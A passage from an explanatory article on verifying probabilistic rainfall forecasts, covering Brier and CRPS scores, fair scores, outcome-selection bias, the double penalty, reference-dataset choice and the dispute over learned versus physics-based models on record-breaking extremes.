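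Corrections to real forecasts can also change resolution. Stovern and colleagues corrected GEFS by quantile mapping, then reweighted the members and spread a small amount of probability around each one. The last two steps made forecasts of more than 10 mm more reliable but added little skill, so the researchers infer that resolution fell by nearly as much as reliability improved. By contrast, for more than 25 mm in the western United States in the cool season, quantile mapping barely improved reliability but noticeably raised skill up to at least three days ahead. It did so by placing the heavy rain more accurately over the mountains.

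The reliability part measures the size of the miscalibration but not its direction. It is the same whether a 50% forecast should have been 30% or 70%, so the verifier still needs the diagram to recognise overconfidence.

### Skill and the choice of reference

A Brier score of 0.0446 means little by itself, because scores for rare events are always small. Saying 0% every day in the town would score 0.05. The Brier skill score compares the forecasts with a reference:

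BSS = 1 − BS / BS_ref

If the reference forecast is always the event's overall frequency, 5%, its score equals the uncertainty part, 0.0475, and the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.0446/0.0475, or 0.06. Replacing the forecaster's two probabilities with the observed frequencies raises the skill to 0.15. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a negative skill means that the reference is better.

The skill score depends on the reference. Suppose that 25 of the 100 days are in the wet season and have four of the events, while the other 75 days have one. A reference that gives 16% in the wet season and 1.3% in the dry season scores 0.0435, so the forecaster's skill drops from 0.06 to −0.03. Skill was higher against the original reference because that reference did not account for the season.

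Stovern and colleagues use a reference that is hard to beat, with a separate frequency for each grid point, month and time of day, while Hess uses one constant frequency for the whole sample. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) uses an ensemble of 50 values from past satellite rainfall estimates as its climatology, and *CSU-PCAST* (2025) compares a learned rainfall ensemble with GEFS. Because the references differ, a skill of 0.2 in one study is not equivalent to 0.2 in another.

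Skill comparisons also require that both forecasts be scored on the same event. In Hess's test, the raw German ensemble had limited skill beyond 12 hours for more than 5 mm of rain in an hour, while the corrected forecasts kept significant skill up to 21 hours. But Hess checked the raw forecasts at points and the corrected ones over an area, counting an event when at least 5% of a circle with a 40 km radius passed the threshold. Some of the difference arises because the area forecast doesn't have to place a storm so precisely.

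When the reference is another model, positive skill means only that the new forecasts are less wrong than that model's. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind records in 2022. They used ECMWF's physics-based ensemble as the reference because a climatology taken from past values gives zero probability to anything beyond the record. They looked at heat that passed the old record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation. Two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Two of the learned ensembles forecast it more than twice as often as it occurred and the other two about a third less often, yet all four scored better than the reference. The test contained only 28 cases of such heat, some probably from the same hot spells.

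### The CRPS worked by hand

The Brier score tests one threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

F(z) is the share of members forecasting z or less, y is the observed amount, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Suppose four members forecast 0, 20, 40 and 100 mm for the town and 60 mm falls.

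| Thresholds | Share of members at or below | Observation at or below | Squared difference | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 mm | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 20 mm | 1.25 mm |
| 20–40 mm | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 20 mm | 5 mm |
| 40–60 mm | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 | 20 mm | 11.25 mm |
| 60–100 mm | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 40 mm | 2.5 mm |

The CRPS is 20 mm. It has the same unit as the rain, and for a single forecast it equals the absolute error. A single run of 100 mm would score 40 mm on this day, so a verifier can use the CRPS to compare one confident forecast directly with an ensemble.

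The same number comes from a formula that uses only distances:

CRPS = average distance from the members to the observation − half the average distance between members

The four members are 60, 40, 20 and 40 mm from the observation, an average of 40 mm. The average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself, is also 40 mm. Half of that is subtracted from the average error, so the CRPS is 40 − 20 = 20 mm. The subtraction lowers the score more when the members are further apart. If they are identical, nothing is subtracted and the score is just their error. In a single case, overconfidence can't be distinguished from any other error. Over many cases it raises the average CRPS, but so does a lack of information about the weather.

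### Comparing ensembles of different sizes

Small ensembles score worse than large ones even when their model is equally good, because their probabilities are rougher estimates. Zhou and colleagues cite the standard result that the Brier score and CRPS of a perfectly reliable ensemble with M members are higher by a fraction 1/M than those of an infinitely large ensemble. A 20-member ensemble therefore scores 5% worse, and a 30-member ensemble 3.3% worse.

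Fair scores remove this penalty. The fair CRPS leaves out each member's distance from itself when it averages the distances between members. In the example, the six pairs of different members are 53.3 mm apart on average, so the fair CRPS is 40 − 26.7 = 13.3 mm. The correction is large because the ensemble has only four members. The fair Brier score is

fair BS = average of [(p − o)² − p(1 − p)/(M − 1)]

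For the town's 50-member ensemble, the second term averages 0.0009. Subtracting it lowers the Brier score from 0.0446 to a fair score of 0.0437 and raises the skill from 0.06 to 0.08.

Fair scores are suitable for comparing the quality of models, for example when one centre has tested 10 members and another 50. They are less suitable for choosing which forecast a flood manager should use today, because they correct for the sampling error of a small ensemble, and that error is still present in the 10-member forecast the manager receives. The correction also assumes that members are interchangeable draws from one distribution, which is not true of the older and newer runs in a time-lagged ensemble.

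Ensemble size matters most when skill is low. Going from 20 to 30 members should reduce the Brier score of a reliable ensemble by 1.6%. This would raise a skill of 0.05 to about 0.065, a gain of almost a third. When Zhou and colleagues made this change, rainfall skill clearly improved at every threshold from 1 to 20 mm a day, but scores for the broad pressure pattern improved only slightly.

### How a good CRPS can hide poor calibration

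The CRPS covers all thresholds and usually all days, so ordinary rainfall amounts dominate its average. It also changes little when the ensemble spread is moderately wrong. The table assumes that forecasts and errors follow bell curves and that the ensemble average is unbiased. The rare extreme in the last column is rainfall more than three typical errors above the ensemble average.

| Spread as a share of the typical error | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Increase in CRPS | Forecast chance of the rare extreme |
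|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | none | 1 in 740 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.3% | 1 in 2,300 |
| 80% | 81% | 1.1% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 70% | 75% | 2.6% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 50% | 59% | 8.1% | 1 in a billion |

If an ensemble's spread is 30% too small, its CRPS is only 2.6% worse, but its forecast probability of the rare extreme is about 150 times too low. A model with this flaw but slightly more accurate averages could easily have the better CRPS and still be far more dangerous to rely on for extremes.

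*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in real forecasts. Asch and colleagues tested three models on temperature and 12-hour rainfall from 2022 to 2024: Google DeepMind's GenCast, ECMWF's learned ensemble, and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines learned parts with equations of motion. In most cases the models' 90% ranges contained the outcome less than 90% of the time. The team then adjusted the ranges continually, widening them after each miss and narrowing them by a ninth as much after each hit, so that one miss offsets nine hits. Five days ahead, the adjusted ranges contained the outcome almost exactly 90% of the time on average, yet the CRPS hardly changed, so it can't be the only test of calibration.

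They also found that the original ranges did worse on days above the 95th percentile of the local climate, and that the adjustment helped only slightly for extreme rain. This part of the evidence is weaker, because choosing days by their outcome makes even a perfect forecast look too narrow. Verifiers can instead use a threshold-weighted CRPS, which scores only amounts above a chosen level but keeps every day.

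### What a few events can establish

The town's 50% forecasts verified on three days out of 10, but a forecaster whose 50% was exactly right would see three or fewer events 17% of the time. The binomial distribution gives the chance of x events in n independent forecasts if the true probability is q:

P(x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × qˣ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value of q at which the chance of x or more events is 2.5%, and the upper end is the value at which the chance of x or fewer events is 2.5%.

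| Forecast | Forecasts made | Events | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 | 2 | 2.2% | 0.3–7.8% |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 21–40% |
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 40–100% |

For the 10 days, 50% lies well inside the interval, so they can't show that the forecaster is overconfident, but 100 such days could. The last row has few forecasts, which is typical of the upper end of a reliability diagram for extreme rain, because an ensemble seldom gives high probabilities there. Its four hits out of four are compatible with a true frequency of 40%. Esperson and Trotta could not judge the high probabilities in their Australian test because they had too few of them.

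Small samples make scores just as uncertain. The reliability part of the Brier score averages above zero even when the forecast probabilities are exactly right, because observed frequencies vary by chance. If the town's 50% and 2% were exactly right, it would still average 0.0027, compared with the 0.0040 measured. The rise in skill from 0.06 to 0.15 also relies on hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand that 30% was the right number. The forecaster's skill would have been 0.21 if one more of the 10 days had passed 25 mm, and −0.16 if one fewer had.

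Adding more places helps less than it seems to. Suppose the town's region has 100 gauges and the forecaster gives 50% for all of them on the same 10 days, with 300 events in 1,000 forecasts. Treating the forecasts as independent gives an interval of 27% to 33%. But a single storm soaks many gauges at once. If the outcomes at any two gauges on the same day have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 forecasts are worth only

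1,000 / [1 + (100 − 1) × 0.3] ≈ 33 independent ones

and the interval is about 14% to 46%. If every storm soaked all the gauges or none, the 1,000 forecasts would be worth 10.

Verifiers usually use bootstrapping to estimate how much a score could vary. They redraw the cases at random, with some repeated and others left out, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. They have to redraw whole storms, because redrawing single gauges would treat neighbouring gauges in one storm as independent evidence. Stovern and colleagues redrew whole days 100 times. They left out the uncertainty interval for any probability group with fewer than 100 samples, but they counted each grid point as a sample. The points were about 30 km apart, so one large storm system could supply 100 samples.

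A bootstrap that redraws single days is not enough if a storm lasts several days. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of GEFS with a paired block bootstrap, which redraws blocks of neighbouring cases and uses the same blocks for both versions. Pairing matters because a difficult storm worsens both scores, and the comparison depends on the difference between them.

Resampling cannot add a kind of storm that the test period lacks. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, point out that evaluations of learned models have so far covered one year, or a few at best, and call for significance tests that span multiple years.

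### NOAA's rainfall record since 2017

NOAA's *GEFS Precipitation Scores* gives yearly scores for rainfall forecasts from GEFS runs that started at 12 UTC from 2017 to 2024. It includes the CRPS and the Brier skill score for forecasts one, three, five and ten days ahead. The Brier skill scores are for rainfall of more than 1, 5, 10 and 25 mm in 24 hours, with climatology as the reference. At all four thresholds, forecasts have more skill one day ahead than ten days ahead.

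Stovern and colleagues' results for version 12 show roughly how quickly skill disappears as the rain gets heavier. They are for six-hour totals on a 3 km grid, a harder test than NOAA's 24-hour totals. "Corrected" forecasts have been through quantile mapping, and those for any rain have also been through the later steps.

| Rain in six hours | October to March | April to September |
|---|---|---|
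| Any measurable rain | East, one day ahead: 0.40 raw, 0.54 corrected | East, one day ahead: about 0.1 raw, 0.37 corrected |
| More than 10 mm | Corrected skill below 0.1 after six days | Corrected skill near zero after seven days in the west and eight in the east |
| More than 25 mm | Marginal raw skill up to three days; corrected skill mostly below 0.1 after that | Little or no raw skill at any lead time |

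The higher skill in the cool season probably reflects the larger weather systems that bring winter rain. But for forecasts of any rain, the eastern cool season had the highest skill of the four combinations of region and season at first and the lowest by day ten.

Changes over the years in NOAA's record are harder to interpret than the decline with lead time. A falling CRPS, which NOAA treats as a sign of better forecasts, can also reflect a dry year, because the score is in millimetres and tends to be lower when less rain falls. The skill score partly corrects for this, although at 25 mm a few large storms can shift a yearly average. Version 12 of the model also replaced version 11 partway through the record, on 23 September 2020. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that the upgrade helped. They compared the two versions over the same period, June 2017 to November 2019, and found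 that version 12 had better Brier scores and more reliable probabilities at 1, 5 and 10 mm a day.

In most places, even NOAA's highest threshold is far below the extreme rainfall that causes floods. There are enough cases at 25 mm in 24 hours to calculate a yearly score, but at 150 mm that score might depend on one or two storms.

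## Verification mistakes that distort results for extreme rain

A verifier can calculate every score correctly and still rank the models wrongly. For extreme rain, the ranking can depend on which days the verifier counts, how closely a forecast storm's position must match the real one's, and which rainfall dataset the verifier treats as the truth.

### Scoring only the days when an extreme occurred

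Testing models only on past floods favours anyone who always predicts disaster. Such a test seems natural because people ask after a flood whether the forecast was any good. More than 25 mm fell on five of the town's 100 days. The forecaster had said 50% on three of those days and 2% on the other two, which gives a Brier score of 0.53 on those five days. A rival who forecasts 100% every day scores a perfect 0 on them. Over all 100 days, the rival scores 0.95 and the forecaster 0.045.

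Scoring only the wet days also penalises a good correction. Changing the forecaster's 50% forecasts to 30% and 2% forecasts to 2.2% improved the score for all 100 days. For the five wet days alone, it worsens the score from 0.53 to 0.68, because the forecaster now gives 30% instead of 50% on three days when heavy rain fell.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its name. It points out that the public often judges forecasts only after a disaster. For example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A forecaster who expects to be judged this way has a reason to exaggerate. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), the forecaster benefits if the disaster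 happens, and nobody checks the exaggerated forecast if it doesn't.

Lerch's team measured the effect in a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast a bell curve centred on it. The climatological forecaster always issued the long-run distribution. The extremist shifted every perfect forecast up by 2.5. Lower scores are better in all three columns.

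| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst over all cases but the best on the extreme ones. In this setup, only a third of an outcome's departure from the average is predictable. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecasts average 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, and the extremist's average 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. The perfect forecasts are too low because outcomes of 2 usually combine a moderate signal with a lot of luck, not because the forecaster made a mistake. When Lerch's team made most of the outcome predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too. The distortion is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict,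 such as small, intense storms several days ahead.

Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving honest probabilities. The Brier score and the CRPS are proper, but they lose this property when the verifier selects days by their outcome. Suppose that g(y) is the forecaster's honest probability density for rainfall y, and only days with more than t count. The density with the best expected score is then

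f(y) = g(y) / P(Y > t) for y above t, and 0 below it

so a forecaster who believes that the chance of more than 100 mm is 10% should forecast 100%.

The remedy is to select thresholds instead of days. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold above t and keeps every day in the average:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

A verifier can also calculate the threshold-weighted CRPS by raising every member and observation below t to t and then computing the ordinary CRPS. For the earlier four-member ensemble of 0, 20, 40 and 100 mm, with t set to 50 mm, the score is 0.75² × 10 + 0.25² × 40 = 8.1 mm if 60 mm falls. If the day stays dry, the score is 0.25² × 50 = 3.1 mm, because the 100 mm member puts a quarter of the probability above 50 mm. The table compares this ensemble with an alarmist who always forecasts exactly 60 mm.

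| Forecast | Score when 60 mm falls | Score when no rain falls | Average over one wet and three dry days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-member ensemble | 8.1 mm | 3.1 mm | 4.4 mm |
| 60 mm for certain | 0 mm | 10 mm | 7.5 mm |

The alarmist gets a perfect score if only the wet day is evaluated. The threshold-weighted CRPS also counts the three false alarms, and the ensemble then scores better. This score also restored the correct ranking in the simulation, as the last column of the first table shows.

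This score leaves out everything below t, so verifiers need the ordinary CRPS too. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, two learned ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble on record winds two days ahead, but their ordinary CRPS for wind was about 19% worse. The weighting also doesn't make up for a shortage of extremes. In simulations with about five extreme cases each, Lerch's team found that significance tests on weighted scores were generally no better at detecting a faulty forecast than tests on unweighted scores.

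Verifiers can safely group cases by forecast, as in a reliability diagram, because the outcome doesn't affect which cases they select. A case study of one flood can show how a model failed. To judge which model is better, verifiers also need the storms that each model forecast but that did not occur.

### Penalising a misplaced storm twice

Suppose that 100 mm of rain is equally likely to fall in either of two neighbouring grid cells, A or B, and that none will fall in the other. The table gives the squared error summed over both cells.

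| Forecast | Rain falls in A | Rain falls in B | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm in A, none in B | 0 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 mm in both | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| No rain in either | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A forecast of 50 mm in both cells scores best, even though that outcome never happens. A forecast of a realistic storm scores no better than a forecast of a dry day. If the storm could fall in any of three cells, the storm forecast would score worse than the dry one, at 13,333 against 10,000, where lower is better. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a forecast that puts the storm in the wrong cell is penalized once for rain that didn't fall there and again for the rain it missed elsewhere.

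The penalty affects both how developers train models and how verifiers rank them. A learned model trained to minimise squared error will spread an uncertain storm over several cells, and a coarse grid has a similar effect. These smooth forecasts get better cell-by-cell scores, but a flood manager who acts at 75 mm would not act on a forecast of 50 mm in both cells.

Probabilistic forecasts reduce the problem. If half of an ensemble's members put the storm in A and half in B, its CRPS summed over the two cells is 50 mm, while each of the three single forecasts in the table has an expected CRPS of 100 mm. To compare single forecasts, verifiers can score neighbourhoods. The High-Resolution Assessment (HiRA) method treats all the forecast cells in a box around a gauge as members of an ensemble. If the box contains A and B, the storm forecast becomes two members, 0 and 100 mm, and its CRPS is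 25 mm whichever cell the storm hits. The smooth forecast becomes two members of 50 mm and has a CRPS of 50 mm, so the storm forecast scores better even when it puts the storm in the wrong cell.

Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, combined this method with the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare GraphCast, started from NOAA's global analysis, with the physics-based HRRR. They scored forecasts of six-hour rainfall up to 48 hours ahead at American weather stations, using 973 daily runs from January 2022 to August 2024. One GraphCast cell covers about the same area as 7 by 9 HRRR cells, roughly 21 by 27 km. They therefore compared the models cell against cell, and then over boxes of equal size.

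| Rain scored | Cell against cell | Boxes of about 21 × 27 km | Boxes of about 63 × 81 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| All amounts | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at all lead times |
| Amounts above the local 99th percentile | GraphCast better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only | HRRR better at short lead times only |

For heavy rain, which model scored better in the short-range comparison depended on the size of the neighbourhood. Larger neighbourhoods improved HRRR's heavy-rain scores more than GraphCast's, as one would expect if the double penalty had been lowering HRRR's scores because its storms are sharper. Loveday and Hertneky suggest that HRRR's early lead may come from the radar data in its starting state.

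The box comparison is also biased, because the smaller box contains one GraphCast amount and 63 HRRR amounts, so only HRRR gets credit for a range of possibilities. Loveday and Hertneky use the fair version of the score, but it can't correct for this because a single amount has no spread. The larger boxes are a better test, with nine GraphCast cells and 567 HRRR cells.

They also tried to measure how well each model separates heavy rain from the rest, regardless of how much rain it tends to produce. GraphCast forecast heavy amounts much less often than the gauges recorded them, partly because a 25 km cell averages out the peaks, while HRRR's amounts matched the gauges closely. Loveday and Hertneky corrected each model's forecasts with a rising curve fitted to the same cases, then compared the corrected forecasts. HRRR was better six hours ahead. From 24 hours ahead, GraphCast was slightly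 better, but not significantly in the larger boxes.

The thresholds are modest for a study of extremes. Six-hour rainfall at a typical site exceeds the 99th percentile about 15 times a year and the 99.9th percentile once or twice. At the higher threshold, HRRR was significantly better only at six hours with the larger boxes.

The right neighbourhood depends on who uses the forecast. Someone checking a phone wants the forecast for one address, so the cell-by-cell score suits that use. A meteorologist who reads a map and allows for storms to shift needs the neighbourhood score. But a neighbourhood box doesn't account for storms that arrive at the wrong time or land outside it, and in mountains it can include cells across a ridge with a different climate.

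### Treating one rainfall dataset as the truth

Suppose an area receives an average of 100 mm of rain, but the verification dataset gives 60 mm. A learned model trained on this dataset forecasts 60 mm, and a physics-based model forecasts 95 mm. The learned model is 40 mm too dry and the physics-based model is 5 mm too dry, but when verified against the dataset, the learned model has no error and the physics-based model appears 35 mm too wet. If verifiers define the event as more than 75 mm, the physics-based model's correct warning also counts as a false alarm.

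Every source of rainfall data has faults that matter for extremes.

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness for heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain gauges | Measure the amount directly | Miss storms that fall between them, and can fail during a storm |
| Radar corrected with gauges, such as the American MRMS dataset | Closest to the truth over a whole region | No coverage in much of the tropics |
| Satellite estimates, such as the multi-satellite IMERG dataset | Cover both land and sea across most of the globe | Errors in converting satellite signals to rain, and in calibrating the result |
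| ERA5 | No gaps, and consistent with the other weather variables | Too much light rain and too little heavy rain |

*Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* compiles measurements of ERA5's rainfall errors, which come mainly from its thunderstorm formulas. In the tropics, ERA5 produces rain about twice as often as several satellite products do, and at the wrong time of day. Large organised clusters of thunderstorms bring more than half of tropical rain, and ERA5 underestimates the rain from them by 25–34%. Its 99th percentile of rainfall is less than half of IMERG's across Indonesia and the surrounding seas, and well below IMERG's in India, Brazil, West Africa, and the central and eastern United States. Errors in IMERG could explain some of these gaps, but comparisons with gauges also show that ERA5 has too much light rain and too little heavy rain.

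A test against ERA5 may not reveal the faults that learned models have inherited from it. A test against a satellite rain product likewise favours newer models that trained on that product. The best reference is therefore one that none of the models trained on. Loveday and Hertneky chose rain gauges partly for this reason.

Gauge readings need checking too. Loveday and Hertneky removed one-minute readings above 38 mm and six-hour totals above 840 mm, because these would be world records. They also dropped any six-hour total with less than five hours of valid data. The second rule is sensible, but if an extreme storm knocks out a gauge for more than an hour, it removes that total from the test.

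Thresholds can also distort results when they come from a different source than the observations. Some stations lacked long records, so Loveday and Hertneky took each station's percentiles from the ERA5 cell around it. ERA5 is too dry over the United States, so these thresholds are probably lower than the gauges' own percentiles. A fixed threshold of 50 mm gave similar results to the 99.9th percentile, which suggests that the choice of threshold did not determine the ranking. Where gauge records are long enough, verifiers can avoid the problem by calculating each threshold from the gauge's own record.

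### The dispute over record-breaking extremes

These mistakes are central to a dispute over whether learned models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that learned single forecasts did worse on record-breaking weather than HRES, ECMWF's physics-based single forecast. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) rescored such forecasts, included rain and found the reverse. In October 2026, Van Velthoven's team and Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared ensembles.

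| Study | Forecasts | Cases in the main score | Weather | Better on records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Single | Records only, in 2018 and 2020 | Heat, cold, wind | HRES |
| Biegert and colleagues | Single, converted to probabilities | All cases in 2020 | Heat, cold, wind, air pressure, rain | Learned (GraphCast) |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Ensembles | All cases in 2022 | Heat, cold, wind | Learned, except one of four for wind |
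| Wessel, Spuler and colleagues | Ensembles | All cases in 2022 | Heat | Learned |

Zhang's team defined records for each grid cell and calendar month from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. In 2020, land areas outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all cases, but HRES had smaller errors in the record cases at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang's team concluded that these models' forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

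The team acknowledges that the main test selects cases by outcome, so they added two others. One used precision (the share of predicted records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records that the model predicted), so it counted both false alarms and misses. The other kept only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record. HRES did better in both tests.

A shortfall that grows with the observed amount is weaker evidence of a cap, because perfect forecasts can show it too. In Lerch's simulation, they are too low by 1.33 when the outcome is 2 and by 2 when it is 3. Van Velthoven's team makes the same argument about any ideal forecast of the average. Learned single forecasts approximate such averages because their developers trained them on squared error, while HRES is one physically possible outcome.

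But smoothing can't explain the whole gap. Suppose HRES were an ideal single run, a random draw from the perfect forecast's distribution in the same simulation. When the outcome is 2, these draws also average 0.67, but their mean squared error is 2.7, compared with 2.0 for the perfect forecast's average. HRES could score better on the records only if it had better information, exaggerated extremes, or were scored against a reference dataset that resembles it.

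The reference did matter for temperature. Zhang's main comparison used ERA5 as the reference for the learned models and ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere from which HRES starts, as the reference for HRES. HRES still did better in a second comparison that used ECMWF's analysis for every model. Van Velthoven's team repeated the 2020 test for forecasts two days ahead and changed only the reference. All three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when checked against ECMWF's analysis. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either reference, so Zhang's wind result is more robust.

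Biegert's team asked how much a user who knows a model's usual errors can learn from a single forecast. For each place and lead time, their method ranks the model's 702 forecasts and uses the observed values to give each one a probability distribution. It chooses the distributions with the best average CRPS, on the condition that a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution. A model that forecasts 60 mm whenever 100 mm falls, and 30 mm whenever 50 mm falls, is therefore not penalized for being too dry. The team then scored these distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using the local record as the threshold.

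The test included 14,417 monthly records for 24-hour rain, spread over 27% of the grid points. GraphCast scored better than HRES on them at every lead time from one to ten days, with the largest gain at short range. It also beat HRES on every other type of record.

This is the only one of the four studies that tested rain, and three features limit what it can show about floods. The grid cells were 1.5 degrees across, or about 165 km at the equator, so a flash flood hardly shows up in them. ERA5, the reference, also supplied GraphCast's training data and starting states. And the team fitted the distributions to the same cases that they scored, so the result measures potential skill with hindsight. If they had fitted the distributions to earlier years, none could have gone beyond the old record, and every model would have scored the same on record-breaking rain. When they fitted Pangu-Weather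 and HRES to 2018–2019 and tested them on 2020, the ranking mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but that check didn't include rain, which Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast.

The two sides have since moved closer to agreement. In a parallel study of heat, cold and wind records in 2022, Biegert's team, which included Zhang, started all the models from the same analysis and checked them against it. Scoring only the records favoured HRES. With the rescoring method, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. The learned models forecast records less often than HRES, so most of their error came from misses, while most of HRES's error came from false alarms. The team attributed the differences in ranking mainly to miscalibration, which post-processing can partly remove, rather than to a lack of information.

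Ensembles avoid comparing an average with a single outcome. Two days ahead, Van Velthoven's four learned ensembles had a threshold-weighted CRPS 18–34% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for record heat and 34–41% better for record cold. For record wind, three were 16–19% better and the fourth was 29% worse. For one model, Google's WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement on heat records came from giving less probability to records that didn't happen. This reduces false alarms but doesn't improve forecasts for days when records fall.

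Wessel and Spuler's team also found gains on record days. Between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the two learned ensembles. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better than those of the raw physics-based ensemble, while post-processing improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%.

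The size of the learned models' advantage depended on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases and ECMWF's analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Against 5,778 weather stations, each with thresholds from its own history, the learned ensembles were 7% and 10% better three days ahead. This gain is smaller but more convincing because neither model trained directly on the station data.

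Zhang's co-author Sebastian Engelke took a firmer view in a May 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), saying that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". According to Physics World, his group is now running its test on learned ensembles. The October results count against his view for heat and, less clearly, for wind, but they don't settle it for rain. Wessel and Spuler's team says it remains an open question whether learned models can forecast rain beyond the historical record, and warns that there may be too few cases to tell.

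The same kind of station test would be possible for rain, with thresholds set from each gauge's own record and every day included in the score. A network of 5,778 gauges would record about 580 ten-year daily totals in an average year, but only about 115 fifty-year totals. Many of the fifty-year totals would come from the same few storms, so a test of the rain that causes the worst floods would need many years of forecasts.

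## How learned weather models produce ensembles

The learned single forecasts and learned ensembles in these tests come from similar neural networks trained to minimise different scores. The choice of score largely determines whether a network produces one smoothed forecast or a set of distinct, realistic ones.

### Training and roll-out

A learned global model predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its recent state. ECMWF's learned system, AIFS, uses two states six hours apart to predict the state six hours after the second. Each state contains temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at many heights, for every cell of a global grid. In FGN, a Google DeepMind model, one predicted state contains about 87 million numbers.

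*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe et al., 2024) describes how ECMWF trains the ensemble version of AIFS. Each training step gives the network two past states from ERA5, compares its output with the state that followed, and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. Training takes 300,000 steps.

A network trained this way forecasts six hours ahead. For a 15-day forecast it runs 60 times, and each output becomes part of the next input. Meteorologists call this roll-out. Errors carry over from one step to the next, so Lang and colleagues then trained the network on chains of two steps, and eventually 12 steps (three days), to reduce the error along the whole chain.

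Roll-out can also leave false features in the forecast. AIFS predicts the change from one state to the next, so to move a storm eastwards it has to cancel the storm exactly at its old position. Any remnant stays there and affects later steps. The first AIFS ensemble limited this by blurring the old state to a grid of about 300 km before adding the predicted change.

### Why squared error smooths out heavy rain

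If Y is the rain that might fall and c is the forecast, then

expected squared error = variance of Y + (mean of Y − c)²

The network can't change the first term, so the best-scoring forecast is the mean of all possible outcomes. That is why 50 mm in both cells scored best for the storm that could hit either of two cells. Smoothing increases with lead time because the storm could be in more places. If 100 mm will fall in one of 20 cells, each equally likely, the best-scoring forecast is 5 mm in all 20, which gives the right total but too little rain in any cell for a flood.

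*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) shows this blurring in forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind trained on squared error, gave a blurry map of the typhoon's moisture one day ahead and a blurrier one 15 days ahead. Both maps looked like the average of an ensemble.

A single forecast from a learned model trained on squared error means something different from a single physics-based run. If a physics-based run gives 100 mm five days ahead, that is one possible outcome among many. The same forecast from a well-trained squared-error model means that the average of the possible outcomes is about 100 mm, which is much stronger evidence of heavy rain. But a modest amount from such a model is weak evidence against an extreme, because averaging lowers the forecast amount when a storm is uncertain.

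### Altering the starting state

The simplest way to get an ensemble from a single-forecast model is to run it from many slightly different starting states. The members then represent uncertainty about the present state of the atmosphere, but not the uncertainty that comes from the network's own faults or from processes too small for its grid.

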